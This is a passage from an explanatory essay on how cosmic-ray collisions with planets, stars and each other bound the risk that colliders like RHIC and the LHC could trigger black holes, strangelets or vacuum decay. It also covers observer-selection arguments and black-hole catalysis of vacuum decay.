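# How cosmic rays and stars bound the risk of a collider catastrophe, and whether AI has comparable evidence

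## How nature repeats collider experiments

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and steers them into each other so that physicists can study the debris. Before two colliders started work, some people feared that the collisions might set off a process that would destroy the Earth, or more than the Earth. They were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which began operating in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which first circulated beams in 2008.

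Physicists answered partly from theory, arguing that the feared processes could not happen. They also pointed to cosmic rays, which are protons and heavier atomic nuclei travelling through space at close to the speed of light. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often more violently than particles collide in any collider, so if such collisions could start a catastrophe, it should have happened already. This argument relies on natural experiments, which are processes in nature that repeat the feared event's conditions many times and have an outcome people can see. Researchers can use such evidence to quantify the risk of something that has never happened. Similar evidence would be useful for artificial intelligence, which some people also fear could end in catastrophe, but it is far from obvious where to look for it.

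### The machines and the three fears

RHIC collided gold nuclei and lighter nuclei. Each proton or neutron (nucleon) in a gold nucleus carried up to 100 GeV. One GeV is a billion electronvolts (eV), slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, and one TeV is a thousand GeV. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), RHIC ran for a quarter of a century and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026. The LHC collides protons and, for part of its time, lead nuclei. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives its design energies as 7 TeV for each proton and about 2.8 TeV for each nucleon of lead.

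People feared three outcomes from both machines. A collision might create a microscopic black hole that grows by swallowing the matter around it until it has consumed the planet. It might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical small lump of matter made of up, down and strange quarks. Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks, but a strangelet could convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter. It could do this only if it had a negative charge, which would attract nuclei, and lasted long enough to come to rest among them.

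### How the fears became public

Worry about RHIC reached the public through the letters page of *Scientific American*. The magazine ran an article on the collider in March 1999, and alarmed readers wrote in. The July issue printed a letter from one of them, Walter Wagner, with a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Smith, 1999), a message to a physics mailing list, reproduces both. Wagner described a small black hole sinking to the centre of the Earth and consuming the planet within minutes. He calculated that RHIC was below the energy needed, but he allowed that his calculations might be wrong and asked whether the machine was "for certain below the threshold".

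Wilczek gave two reasons not to worry. Cosmic rays already cause nuclear collisions of higher energy in the atmosphere, "so if a disaster were possible, it would have already occurred", and physicists had explored similar conditions in enough detail to trust their theory. He called the black hole scenario incredible. His letter was meant to reassure, but it also introduced the public to a possibility that Wagner had not mentioned and that later concerned the safety reviewers most. He wrote that RHIC might produce strangelets, and that someone might worry about a transition like that of "ice-9", the fictional ice that freezes all the water it touches. He thought this implausible too, since strangelets, if they exist, "are not aggressive".

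On 18 July 1999 the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and Brookhaven received calls and emails from several continents, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, replied the next day that there was no chance of disaster and that he had asked experts to write up the arguments. Held (1999) forwarded his statement to the same mailing list, along with a *Newsday* report in which Marburger said he had made that decision several weeks before the headline. The panel members were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Their findings, which Brookhaven released on 6 October, gave no reason to delay the collider. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, is the published version.

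CERN published two similar safety reviews of the LHC. The first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Five years later, with the LHC nearly finished, Physics World reported that Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, had filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop it from starting. CERN had by then commissioned the update by Ellis and colleagues, which reached the same conclusion on stronger evidence. An outside check was important because four of the update's five authors worked at CERN. Five days before the first beam, CERN (2008) announced that five members of its external Scientific Policy Committee had examined the update in detail and that the full committee of twenty had endorsed it.

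### Matching a cosmic ray to a collider

A cosmic ray needs far more energy than a particle in a collider's beam to make the same new particles. In the LHC, two protons collide head-on with equal and opposite momentum. Their total momentum is zero, so nothing has to keep moving afterwards and the whole 7 + 7 = 14 TeV is available to make new particles. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus in the air or in rock. The debris has to carry the ray's momentum onward, so most of the energy goes into that forward motion. Physicists call the energy available to make new particles the centre-of-mass energy.

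Special relativity supplies the conversion. If a ray of energy E strikes a proton of mass m at rest, and E is very large, then

E_cm² ≈ 2mc² × E, or, turned round, E ≈ E_cm² / 2mc².

The energy mc² of a proton at rest is 0.938 GeV. To match the LHC's 14 TeV (14,000 GeV), a cosmic ray hitting such a proton therefore needs 14,000² / (2 × 0.938) ≈ 10⁸ GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV, about 7,000 times the energy of the LHC collision. The most energetic cosmic rays on record carry around 10²⁰ eV, a thousand times more. Because centre-of-mass energy grows only with the square root of the cosmic ray's energy, their collisions reach about thirty times the LHC's 14 TeV.

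The conversion depends on special relativity holding at these speeds, which is probably the safest assumption in the argument. In its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, an opinion on the 2008 review, the CERN Scientific Policy Committee noted that laboratories have tested the theory at speeds at least as great as the one separating the two points of view, and that cosmic-ray data agree with it at more than ten times the equivalent LHC energy.

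For heavy nuclei, the calculation is done per nucleon. Two nucleons colliding in RHIC have a combined energy of 200 GeV, which is equivalent to about 20 TeV per nucleon for a nucleus hitting a stationary target, the figure that Jaffe and colleagues use. The danger depends more on how concentrated the energy is than on the total. They point out that a bat hitting a fastball involves far more energy than any accelerator collision. RHIC's concentration of energy was unremarkable even in 1999, since earlier machines had already collided individual quarks and electrons at higher energies. RHIC differed by colliding hundreds of quarks at once. A fair natural counterpart therefore has to involve heavy nuclei on both sides, and these are rarer than protons among cosmic rays.

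### Counting the collisions

The count for protons is simple enough to do by hand. Ellis and colleagues start from the measured flux of cosmic rays with energies of 10¹⁷ eV or more. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them arrive on each square centimetre of the Earth every second, or one in roughly 600,000 years. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 of these rays strike it each second. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, that adds up to more than 3 × 10²² impacts.

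Against this stands the output of the LHC. At its design rate the machine produces about a billion proton collisions per second in each of its two largest detectors, for about ten million seconds a year, and Ellis and colleagues expected each detector to collect about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life. Dividing the impacts by the 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions of both detectors gives a little under 200,000, which they round down: cosmic rays have carried out the LHC's programme on Earth about a hundred thousand times. (CERN's summary for the public, *Safety of the LHC*, has "about a million". It shows no working, and the smaller figure is the one to use.)

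The LHC's actual record changes this comparison only slightly. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) puts the third run, which ended this summer, at about 4 × 10¹⁶ proton collisions in each large detector, at 13.6 TeV. By the same conversion, all three runs total a little over half of the planned 10¹⁷. An upgraded machine is due to take over in 2030 and is meant to bring the data to around six times the present amount. That would be about three times what the 2008 review assumed, so the number of LHC programmes that cosmic rays have already completed on Earth would fall to a third.

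A more serious correction is needed because the count treats each ray as a single proton, and some rays are heavier nuclei. A nucleus with A nucleons shares its energy among them, so it needs A times as much energy to match the LHC. The number of rays above a given energy falls roughly as the inverse square of that energy, so only about 1/A² as many qualify. Each of them brings A nucleons, which leaves the count lower by a factor of about A. Ellis and colleagues give this reduction in a footnote, for the case where all the rays are heavy. The footnote matters more now because *Recent measurements of the spectrum and composition of cosmic rays* (2025), a review of ground-based detectors, confirms that the mix becomes heavier towards 10¹⁷ eV, where the LHC comparison begins. In the worst case, with nothing but iron (A = 56), the hundred thousand programmes shrink to somewhat under two thousand.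 The real mix includes lighter nuclei, so the true figure lies between the two.

The Sun has about a hundred times the Earth's radius and ten thousand times its surface area, so cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes there. Our galaxy holds about 10¹¹ stars of similar size and the visible universe about 10¹¹ similar galaxies, which brings the total to 10³¹ programmes so far, with 3 × 10¹³ more every second. This total assumes that stars everywhere receive cosmic rays at about the rate the Sun does. No detector can check that in a distant galaxy, but the total is so large that an error of a few powers of ten would hardly matter.

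In a *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American* that went online in July 1999, Wagner objected that reports of cosmic rays above 4 million GeV, about the energy a gold nucleus needs to match RHIC, were very rare and had wide margins of error. His objection is now out of date as far as energy is concerned. Modern detector arrays have measured the spectrum from about 2 million GeV upwards, and the Pierre Auger Collaboration (2021), in *The energy spectrum of cosmic rays beyond the turn-down*, combined two arrays in Argentina to measure it from 100 million GeV to the highest energies known. It is harder to establish how many of those rays are nuclei as heavy as gold. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurement of nuclei much heavier than iron above 10 GeV per nucleon, so they had to extrapolate.

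### From survival to a bound

Suppose N natural collisions have occurred, each with the same small, independent probability p of starting a catastrophe. The chance that none of them did is (1 − p)^N, which is very nearly e^(−Np) for small p. If p were as large as 3/N, this chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. If we observe that no catastrophe has happened, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. A collider that makes n collisions of the same kind has a total risk of about np, which is then below about 3n/N.

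For the LHC and the Sun, N is a billion times n, so the Sun's survival limits the risk from one LHC programme to 3 in a billion. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% increases that limit only to 7 in a billion. Jaffe and colleagues leave out this factor of 3 or 7 and divide n by N, which is harmless when the answer is this small. The same calculation for each target is shown below, alongside the all-iron case.

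| Target that has survived | LHC programmes completed by cosmic rays | Bound on the risk of one programme | Bound if every ray were iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Sun | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Stars of the visible universe | 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |

These bounds are upper limits on a probability, not estimates of it. The Earth's row does not mean that the LHC had 3 chances in 100,000 of destroying the world. The bound would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ even if the true probability were exactly zero, as theory suggests, because a hundred thousand trials cannot exclude anything smaller. Only more trials can lower it. Whether a bound is low enough is a separate question, and Jaffe and colleagues expressly declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

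### Four conditions

The formula takes for granted that a natural collision is a faithful stand-in for an artificial one, and that its result would have come to light. Spelled out, a natural experiment has to meet four conditions before its bound means anything:

1. There have been many trials, and someone can count them.
2. The natural event resembles the artificial one in every respect that matters.
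3. The dangerous product, once made, stays in the target.
4. The catastrophe, had it happened, would be visible now.

Errors in the count matter least. If N is ten times too high, the bound is ten times too low, but a bound as low as the one from the stars would still be low after many such errors.

The bound fails if the danger arises only under some condition that the natural collisions lack, because then none of them tested it. Wagner also made an argument of this kind, suggesting that a strangelet would probably need liquid helium to start growing, and that cosmic rays never strike near any. A determined critic can always find such a difference, since no two experiments are alike in everything. Jaffe and colleagues protested that no limit can survive "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". That is fair, but it also means that the argument from nature always depends on theory, since physics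 is the only basis for judging which differences matter.

The argument is harder to apply to black holes and strangelets because the product may not stay in the target. A cosmic ray's debris flies onward at great speed, while a collider's may be nearly at rest. Suppose that only a fraction f of the natural products stop inside the body they were made in. The number of useful trials is then f × N, and the bound weakens to 3n/(fN). If one product in a thousand stops, the bound is a thousand times weaker. If none does, the body's survival gives no bound, so the Earth's hundred thousand programmes can't limit the risk from a particle that passes straight through the planet when a cosmic ray makes it but stays when the LHC does.

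The CERN reviewers also considered magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which in some theories could make protons decay. A monopole's magnetic charge would be so large that it would interact strongly with any matter it crossed, and the Earth would stop and trap it whatever its initial speed. If cosmic rays had been making dangerous monopoles, the Earth would have been collecting them for 4.5 billion years.

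Whether the damage would be noticed depends on its scale and on whether anyone survives to observe it. An exploding star would be visible from far away. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival is harder to interpret as evidence than the survival of other bodies.

The third condition does not apply to vacuum decay. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee observed that a bubble of new vacuum would expand however it was moving and wherever it formed, even in a distant galaxy. Because the bubble would not have to stop inside anything, collisions in empty space count as trials, as well as those in planets and stars.

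## Vacuum decay and the collisions in our past

Vacuum decay would be the worst of the three feared outcomes because it would destroy far more than the Earth. Natural collisions have also had more chances to trigger it than either of the other two.

Space with every particle removed still contains fields. One of them, the Higgs field, gives elementary particles their mass. It has the same value everywhere, about 246 GeV, and stays there because any small change would take energy. Physicists call such a settled state a vacuum, and Jaffe and colleagues compare possible vacua to the solid and liquid phases of water. If another vacuum has less energy than ours, but the field would have to cross a barrier of higher energy to reach it, our vacuum is metastable, like a ball lying in a hollow partway down a hillside.

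### How a bubble would grow

The decay would start in one small place. Suppose the field crosses the barrier inside a ball of radius R. The new vacuum releases energy in proportion to the ball's volume, but the wall around it costs energy in proportion to its area. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, reviews the simplest case, in which the wall is thin. If the wall costs σ per unit of area and the two vacua differ by ε per unit of volume, the bubble's energy is

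E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

In a small bubble the cost of the wall dominates, so the bubble shrinks and vanishes. Beyond R = 2σ/ε, growing releases more energy than it costs, and the bubble expands. To reach that size, either something has to put 16πσ³/3ε² of energy into the right spot, or the field has to tunnel through the barrier, which quantum mechanics allows but makes very rare. A bubble that tunnels into existence with no outside energy starts at r_c = 3σ/ε, where the two terms cancel. After a time t its radius is

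r = √(r_c² + c²t²),

so its wall soon moves at practically the speed of light. A real Higgs bubble would have a thick wall. That changes the numbers, but the surface still competes with the volume.

### What the Higgs and top masses imply

Measurements can partly settle whether a lower vacuum exists. In the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, the energy of a very strong Higgs field depends on a number λ, which measures how strongly the field acts on itself. λ changes slowly as the field gets stronger, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes it down. If λ falls below zero, the energy on the far side of the barrier drops below that of our vacuum.

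The Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV. In 2024 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations, which run the LHC's two largest detectors, combined their early measurements of the top quark's mass and obtained 172.5 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 GeV. For masses close to these, *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia 2022) gives a field value of around 10¹¹ GeV as the threshold at which λ turns negative; Strumia's 2023 paper gives 10¹⁰. Lowering the top mass by 1 GeV raises the threshold roughly tenfold, and a somewhat lighter top or a somewhat stronger nuclear force would remove the instability altogether. The measurements therefore favour a metastable vacuum without establishing it, and Strumia thinks a new electron or muon collider would be needed to settle the question. The calculation also assumes that no undiscovered particle affects λ between the LHC's energies and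 energies almost a million times higher.

A metastable vacuum can still last an extremely long time. The chance that a bubble forms by tunneling in one bubble-sized patch of space and time is about e^(−S), and Strumia's 2022 paper puts S at roughly 2,000. Our past contains about e⁵⁰⁰ such patches, so the chance that the vacuum would have decayed by itself before now is about e^(−1500), or 10⁻⁶⁵⁰. The remaining worry is that a violent collision might trigger the decay.

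### Every collision in our past light cone

According to Jaffe and colleagues, the proposal to build RHIC prompted Piet Hut and Martin Rees to take up that worry in *How Stable Is Our Vacuum?* (1983). Our past light cone consists of all the places and times from which a signal could have reached us by now. A bubble that started anywhere inside it would already have arrived, and none has. Every energetic collision in that region, whether in a star or between galaxies, therefore counts as a trial with a harmless outcome.

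The formula for the bubble's radius is equivalent to r² − c²t² = r_c². In special relativity, r² − c²t² has the same value for all observers moving at constant velocity, so a bubble formed in fast-moving debris would grow just as one formed at rest would.

Since empty space counts, Hut and Rees could use collisions between two cosmic rays. These are rare, but a head-on meeting of two equally energetic rays makes all their energy available, as in a collider. If ρ is the number of rays in a cubic metre, a the effective target area of each, and T the time during which they have been flying about, the number of collisions in our past light cone is roughly

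N ≈ ρ²ac × (cT)³T.

Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, retrace the calculation for rays above 10²⁰ eV. A volume fifty times the Earth's contains about one such ray, each ray's target area is about 10⁻⁵² square metres, and T is ten billion years. The product is of the order of a million, and Hut and Rees quoted 10⁵. With newer data from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, Mack and McNees get only a few thousand, because the flux falls steeply at the highest energies.

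A few thousand trials cannot exclude a very small probability, but they do show that collisions with about seven million times the LHC's energy are not reliably fatal. The tight bound at the LHC's own energy comes from cosmic-ray collisions with stars, which are equivalent to 10³¹ LHC programmes.

All the counts of collisions between cosmic rays assume that the rays are spread evenly through space, which probably makes the counts much too low. Strumia points out that the rays must be far denser near the objects that accelerate them, perhaps young neutron stars or the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. This could multiply the number of collisions by a factor of between a million and 10⁵⁹, depending on the source.

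Nobody knew whether colliding protons or colliding heavy nuclei, like those at RHIC, would be more likely to disturb the vacuum, so Hut and Rees counted both kinds of collision. Jaffe and colleagues later updated the figure for nuclei. Two iron nuclei meeting head-on in space need only 100 GeV per nucleon each to match RHIC. Detectors have measured iron in cosmic rays well above that energy, up to about 2 TeV per nucleon.

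According to the update, about 10⁴⁷ iron–iron collisions at RHIC's energy or above have occurred in our past light cone. RHIC's planners expected 2 × 10¹¹ gold–gold collisions over ten years. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum is below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. To avoid relying on iron, the panel also calculated a bound using all elements about as heavy as gold, which are some 10⁻⁵ times as common as iron. Both nuclei in a collision have to be heavy, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

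That last bound is slightly too low because it omits a factor in the panel's own formula, (56/A)^2.7, that accounts for the mass of the nuclei. Including this factor for gold (A = 197) reduces the number of collisions to about 3 × 10³⁵ and raises the bound to 6 × 10⁻²⁵. The panel also extrapolated the abundance of gold from lower energies, where the proportions match those in the solar system. Even if gold were a thousand times rarer than the panel assumed, the bound would still be below 10⁻¹⁸. The same formula gives a few times 10³⁰ natural collisions of nuclei as heavy as lead at the LHC's 2.8 TeV per nucleon, so the bound for a trillion lead collisions at the LHC would also be below 10⁻¹⁸.

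The panel relied on these counts because it thought theory alone could not give an unequivocal bound. Strumia has since calculated that a Higgs bubble large enough to grow would consist of about a thousand overlapping Higgs particles, with a total energy of around 500 joules. That is about ten times the energy of the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected, and about two hundred million times that of an LHC collision.

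Even with enough energy, two colliding particles would almost never turn into a thousand particles in the right arrangement. He puts the suppression at roughly e^(−1000), while even on generous assumptions fewer than e¹⁶⁰ sufficiently energetic cosmic-ray collisions have ever happened. An earlier analysis, *Can Cosmic Ray Catalysed Vacuum Decay Dominate Over Tunnelling?*, found a similar threshold. It calculated that cosmic rays would already have triggered the decay if the exponent were below about 130.

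On this account, the vacuum's survival is expected, and the cosmic-ray record is mainly useful as evidence against dangers from physics that nobody has thought of. But Strumia also estimates that a thousand particles have never collided at once at such energies anywhere in nature. A far-future machine designed to make them do so would have no natural precedent, unlike RHIC and the LHC, which collide particles or nuclei in pairs.

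### The trouble with survivors

All these bounds start from the fact that no bubble has reached us, but if one had, nobody would be here to discuss it. We also could not have watched a bubble destroy another galaxy, because its wall would reach us together with the light from the destruction. Anyone who looks for evidence of vacuum decay will therefore find none, however common it is. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can look at the evidence.

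In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, an extended version of a short article in *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected to the RHIC panel's reasoning. They wrote that our survival is consistent with vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, because the Earth might simply have been extremely lucky. For strangelets or black holes, one can check bodies whose destruction would have left us unharmed, such as the other planets. Vacuum decay allows no such check, so they used the date of the Earth's formation, which is evidence that survivorship would not distort.

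Suppose that catastrophes strike any given region at random, on average once in a time τ. The chance that a region remains untouched for a time t is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, nearly all civilisations must arise early, before a catastrophe strikes their region, and civilisations on late-forming planets would be rare. The question is whether the Earth, which formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, formed later than we would expect if τ were short.

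Tegmark and Bostrom took a published model of when habitable planets form, which already allows for the slow build-up of heavy elements and nearby exploding stars. They multiplied the number of planets formed at each time t_p by e^(−t_p/τ), the chance that the region had survived until then, and rescaled the results to add up to one. This gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should find for their own planets. With a τ of one billion years, for example, a planet formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang counts about sixty times as much as one formed 4.1 billion years later, when the Earth was (e^4.1 ≈ 60).

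The answer doesn't depend on how long intelligent life takes to evolve, about which we know very little. If a planet forms at time t_p and observers appear a time t_o later, the region has to survive for t_p + t_o. The chance of that is e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels in the rescaling.

At 95% confidence, τ must be more than 2.5 billion years, because a shorter τ would make it too unlikely for Earth to have formed as late as it did. At 99.9% confidence the limit is 1.1 billion years, which Tegmark and Bostrom round to less than one natural catastrophe per billion years. They relied on the RHIC panel's report for the estimate that natural events of the dangerous kind are at least a thousand times as frequent as artificial ones. Dividing 10⁻⁹ a year by a thousand gives their bound of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators.

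Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that the calculation contains a basic mistake. Most catastrophes can only destroy a planet that already exists. If they strike at a constant rate after a planet forms, a planet that forms late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that forms early, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's formation date. The factor e^(−t_p/τ) belongs in the formula only if a catastrophe before the planet formed would have prevented it from forming, and an asteroid passing through long before then would not have done so.

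This objection seems right for asteroids, strangelets and black holes, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay. A bubble that sweeps through a region prevents any planet from forming there later, so the factor is correct for this one catastrophe. Vacuum decay is also the only catastrophe for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the date of the Earth's formation.

Kent also rejected the panel's inference from natural collisions to accelerators, because on sufficiently cautious assumptions its argument makes natural events only ten times as frequent as artificial ones. He added that a yearly risk of 10⁻¹² of destroying the Earth is not obviously small enough, given what is at stake. But for vacuum decay, both ratios are far too low. Spread over the age of the universe, the 3 × 10³⁵ natural collisions of gold-like nuclei come to about 2 × 10²⁵ a year, against 2 × 10¹⁰ a year at RHIC. Dividing 10⁻⁹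 by this ratio of about 10¹⁵ gives a bound of about 10⁻²⁴ a year.

Correcting for the bias weakens the lower bound on τ by less than a factor of two. If one took 13.8 billion years of survival at face value, the rule of 3 for null results would put τ above 4.6 billion years at 95% confidence. The Earth's date puts it above 2.5 billion. The astronomer Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that even the corrected bound is conservative. The past light cone of any place grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so bubbles that form at a steady rate would make late planets rarer still.

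### Whether the bias exists

Philosophers disagree about whether survivors need any such correction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the general case that they do in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in our past, and observers had a probability Q of coming through it. Among the possible histories that end with observers, the proportion that contain the catastrophe is

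PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is a half and Q is a tenth, this is only 9%, so survivors who estimate the risk from their own history would usually get a figure that is far too low. For vacuum decay Q is zero, so no survivor finds a catastrophe in their past, whatever P is.

Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that the historical record is not biased in this way. If you take your own existence as given before looking at the record, then when Q is zero, a clean record was certain and tells you nothing about P. But you might also count your existence as evidence. The chance that history would produce both a clean record and somebody to read it was 1 − P, which is high only if P is low. On this view, survival is ordinary evidence of safety.

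The philosopher John Leslie's firing-squad story makes the second view attractive. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. The usual reply is that a large enough universe will have some survivors even if P is high, and all of them will be tempted to reason like the prisoner. It is an old and unsettled question about reasoning from one's own existence whether "I survived" is then stronger evidence than "somebody survived".

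For colliders, at least, whether survival counts as evidence makes little difference to the bound. If it does, Hut and Rees's argument holds as it stands, and if it doesn't, the date of the Earth's formation still gives a bound nearly as strong, provided we can treat the Earth as a typical inhabited planet.

### Black holes as triggers

Water tends to boil first around scratches and specks of dust, and a vacuum might also decay first around an impurity. Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015), in *Vacuum metastability with black holes*, proposed that a very small black hole could act as one. Black holes are thought to lose mass by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted, and to become hotter as they shrink. In the 2015 calculation, a small enough hole starts a bubble of new vacuum before it finishes evaporating. That result held only for bubbles with thin walls. Their later paper, *The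 fate of the Higgs vacuum* (2016), extended it to bubbles of any profile.

*Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018) puts the dangerous black hole masses at 10⁵ to 10⁹ times the Planck mass, which is very roughly from a gram to several kilograms. Black holes of up to 10¹⁵ grams that formed in the early universe would have had time to shrink into that range. If the vacuum is metastable and the mechanism works, no black hole in our past light cone can have shrunk that far.

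No collider could make a black hole that weighs a gram. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong at a much lower energy, called the fundamental scale, and colliding particles could form far lighter holes. Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, found that these lighter holes could also trigger vacuum decay. Their result applies only if the fundamental scale lies above the energy at which the Higgs field becomes unstable, which is at least 10⁸ GeV. The LHC reaches 14,000 GeV, so it could not make such holes, but colliding cosmic rays could. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) had already concluded that cosmic-ray collisions more energetic than the LHC's have left the vacuum intact.

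Mack and McNees reversed this argument, using our survival to learn about extra dimensions. If gravity became strong at a given scale, cosmic rays would have made a certain number of small black holes in our past light cone. If each was likely to destroy the vacuum, our survival rules out that scale. They left out rays above about 3 × 10¹⁹ eV, since these probably cannot cross the universe without losing energy to the radiation that fills it. With one extra dimension and a fundamental scale of about 3 × 10¹⁸ eV, the remaining rays would still have made 1.6 × 10¹¹ black holes. At twice that scale the number is 2.6 million, and just beyond it none of the remaining rays has enough energy to make one. They excluded scales from 10¹⁷ to about 6 × 10¹⁸ eV for one extra dimension, and from 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁸ eV for six. The LHC's searches had reached about 10¹³ eV.

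The limit depends on several assumptions, which Mack and McNees acknowledge. The vacuum has to be metastable, black holes have to trigger its decay in any number of dimensions, and the Higgs instability has to set in at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ eV, although its most likely range is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ eV. In that more likely range, the limit no longer excludes anything. *Signatures of microscopic black holes and extra dimensions at future neutrino telescopes* (2019) makes the converse inference that if a telescope detected such black holes forming, this would be indirect evidence of new physics that keeps the vacuum stable.

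The claim that small black holes trigger the decay has since lost much of its support. Strumia objected in 2022 that the original calculations describe a black hole surrounded by radiation as hot as itself, whereas a real one radiates into much colder space. The calculations also left out the heat's effect on the Higgs field, which is to raise the barrier to decay. With that effect included, he argued, the exponent stays at around 2π/|λ|, or several hundred, whereas a single black hole would be dangerous only if the exponent fell to about 50. He did not compute the exponent's exact value for a black hole in empty space.

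Others have since attempted that harder case. Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, studied a thin-walled bubble around a black hole formed by a collapsing star. He found that the hole makes decay only slightly more likely, and that the effect is greatest at one mass and fades away for smaller holes. Hu, Kamada and Shkerin (2026), in *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath*, studied a hole surrounded by cooler radiation, as in the early universe, but in a simplified model with one dimension of space. They still call the subject an open problem.

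Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026) made the most direct calculation so far in *False vacuum decay around black holes*. They solved the equations numerically in three dimensions of space for a simple field with a false vacuum. In their model the chance of decay is about e^(−F), where F is 91/g² in empty space and g is a small number that sets how strongly the field interacts. Near a black hole of the size that most promotes decay, F falls to 48/g², which hugely increases the rate. For still smaller and hotter holes, F rises again to between 52/g² and 65/g², so decay remains exponentially rare. They explain this by noting that a hole's radiation thins out with distance, so however hot the hole is, too little energy is left farther out to build a whole bubble.

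Gazizov and colleagues and Rossi disagree about the smallest holes, which have no effect at all in Rossi's calculation. They agree that the effect does not grow without limit as the hole shrinks. The original proposal was alarming because it predicted such growth. Neither calculation uses the actual Higgs potential, so the question is still open, but the limit on extra dimensions now rests on the premise that small black holes trigger vacuum decay, which is probably false. The safety of colliders never depended on that premise, because if small black holes did trigger vacuum decay, the ones made by cosmic rays would have done it long ago, however fast they were moving.

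## Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

A strangelet, unlike a bubble of new vacuum, would have to stop in matter to do any harm. Debris from cosmic-ray impacts moves fast, so it is a less exact match for a collider's debris. The RHIC panel still obtained a strong bound from the survival of the Moon, but that bound depends on an assumption about how fast strangelets would move.

### Why strange matter might be stable

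No two identical quarks can occupy the same state, so when many up and down quarks are packed together, most have to occupy high-energy states. Strange quarks are heavier, but their low-energy states are empty. Past a certain density, matter can lower its energy by turning some up and down quarks into strange ones, until it holds all three kinds in roughly equal numbers. Physicists call the result strange matter. It is most likely to form in the core of a neutron star, where gravity supplies the pressure.

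Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that strange matter might be stable without any pressure on it and have less energy per nucleon than iron, the most stable of ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei could exist even if this were true. The weak interaction, the force behind some forms of radioactivity, can turn ordinary quarks into strange ones, but a nucleus with just one strange quark has more energy than it had before. Dozens of the 168 quarks in an iron nucleus would have to turn strange at the same moment to lower its energy, which practically never happens. A lump that already had its strange quarks would not need this simultaneous change.

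Physicists have not established from theory whether Bodmer and Witten were right. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, is well tested but too hard to solve at these densities, so physicists use simplified models. Di Clemente, Casolino and colleagues (2024), in *Strange quark matter as dark matter*, report that strange matter can be stable in models that treat a lump as quarks confined in a bag, but not in another common family of models. Analyses of heavy-ion collisions have since excluded most of the parameter values at which strange matter was stable in the original bag model. A superconducting form of quark matter, in which the quarks pair up, could still be stable.

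### How a strangelet would grow

Jaffe and colleagues worked step by step through the consequences of making a strangelet, which they believed nobody had studied in detail before. In their scenario, a collision makes a small, negatively charged strangelet. If it survives for about 10⁻⁷ seconds, it can slow down and stop in the material around the detector, where a positively charged nucleus attracts it. The strangelet drops into the lowest orbit around the nucleus, touches it and absorbs several of its protons and neutrons, which releases energy.

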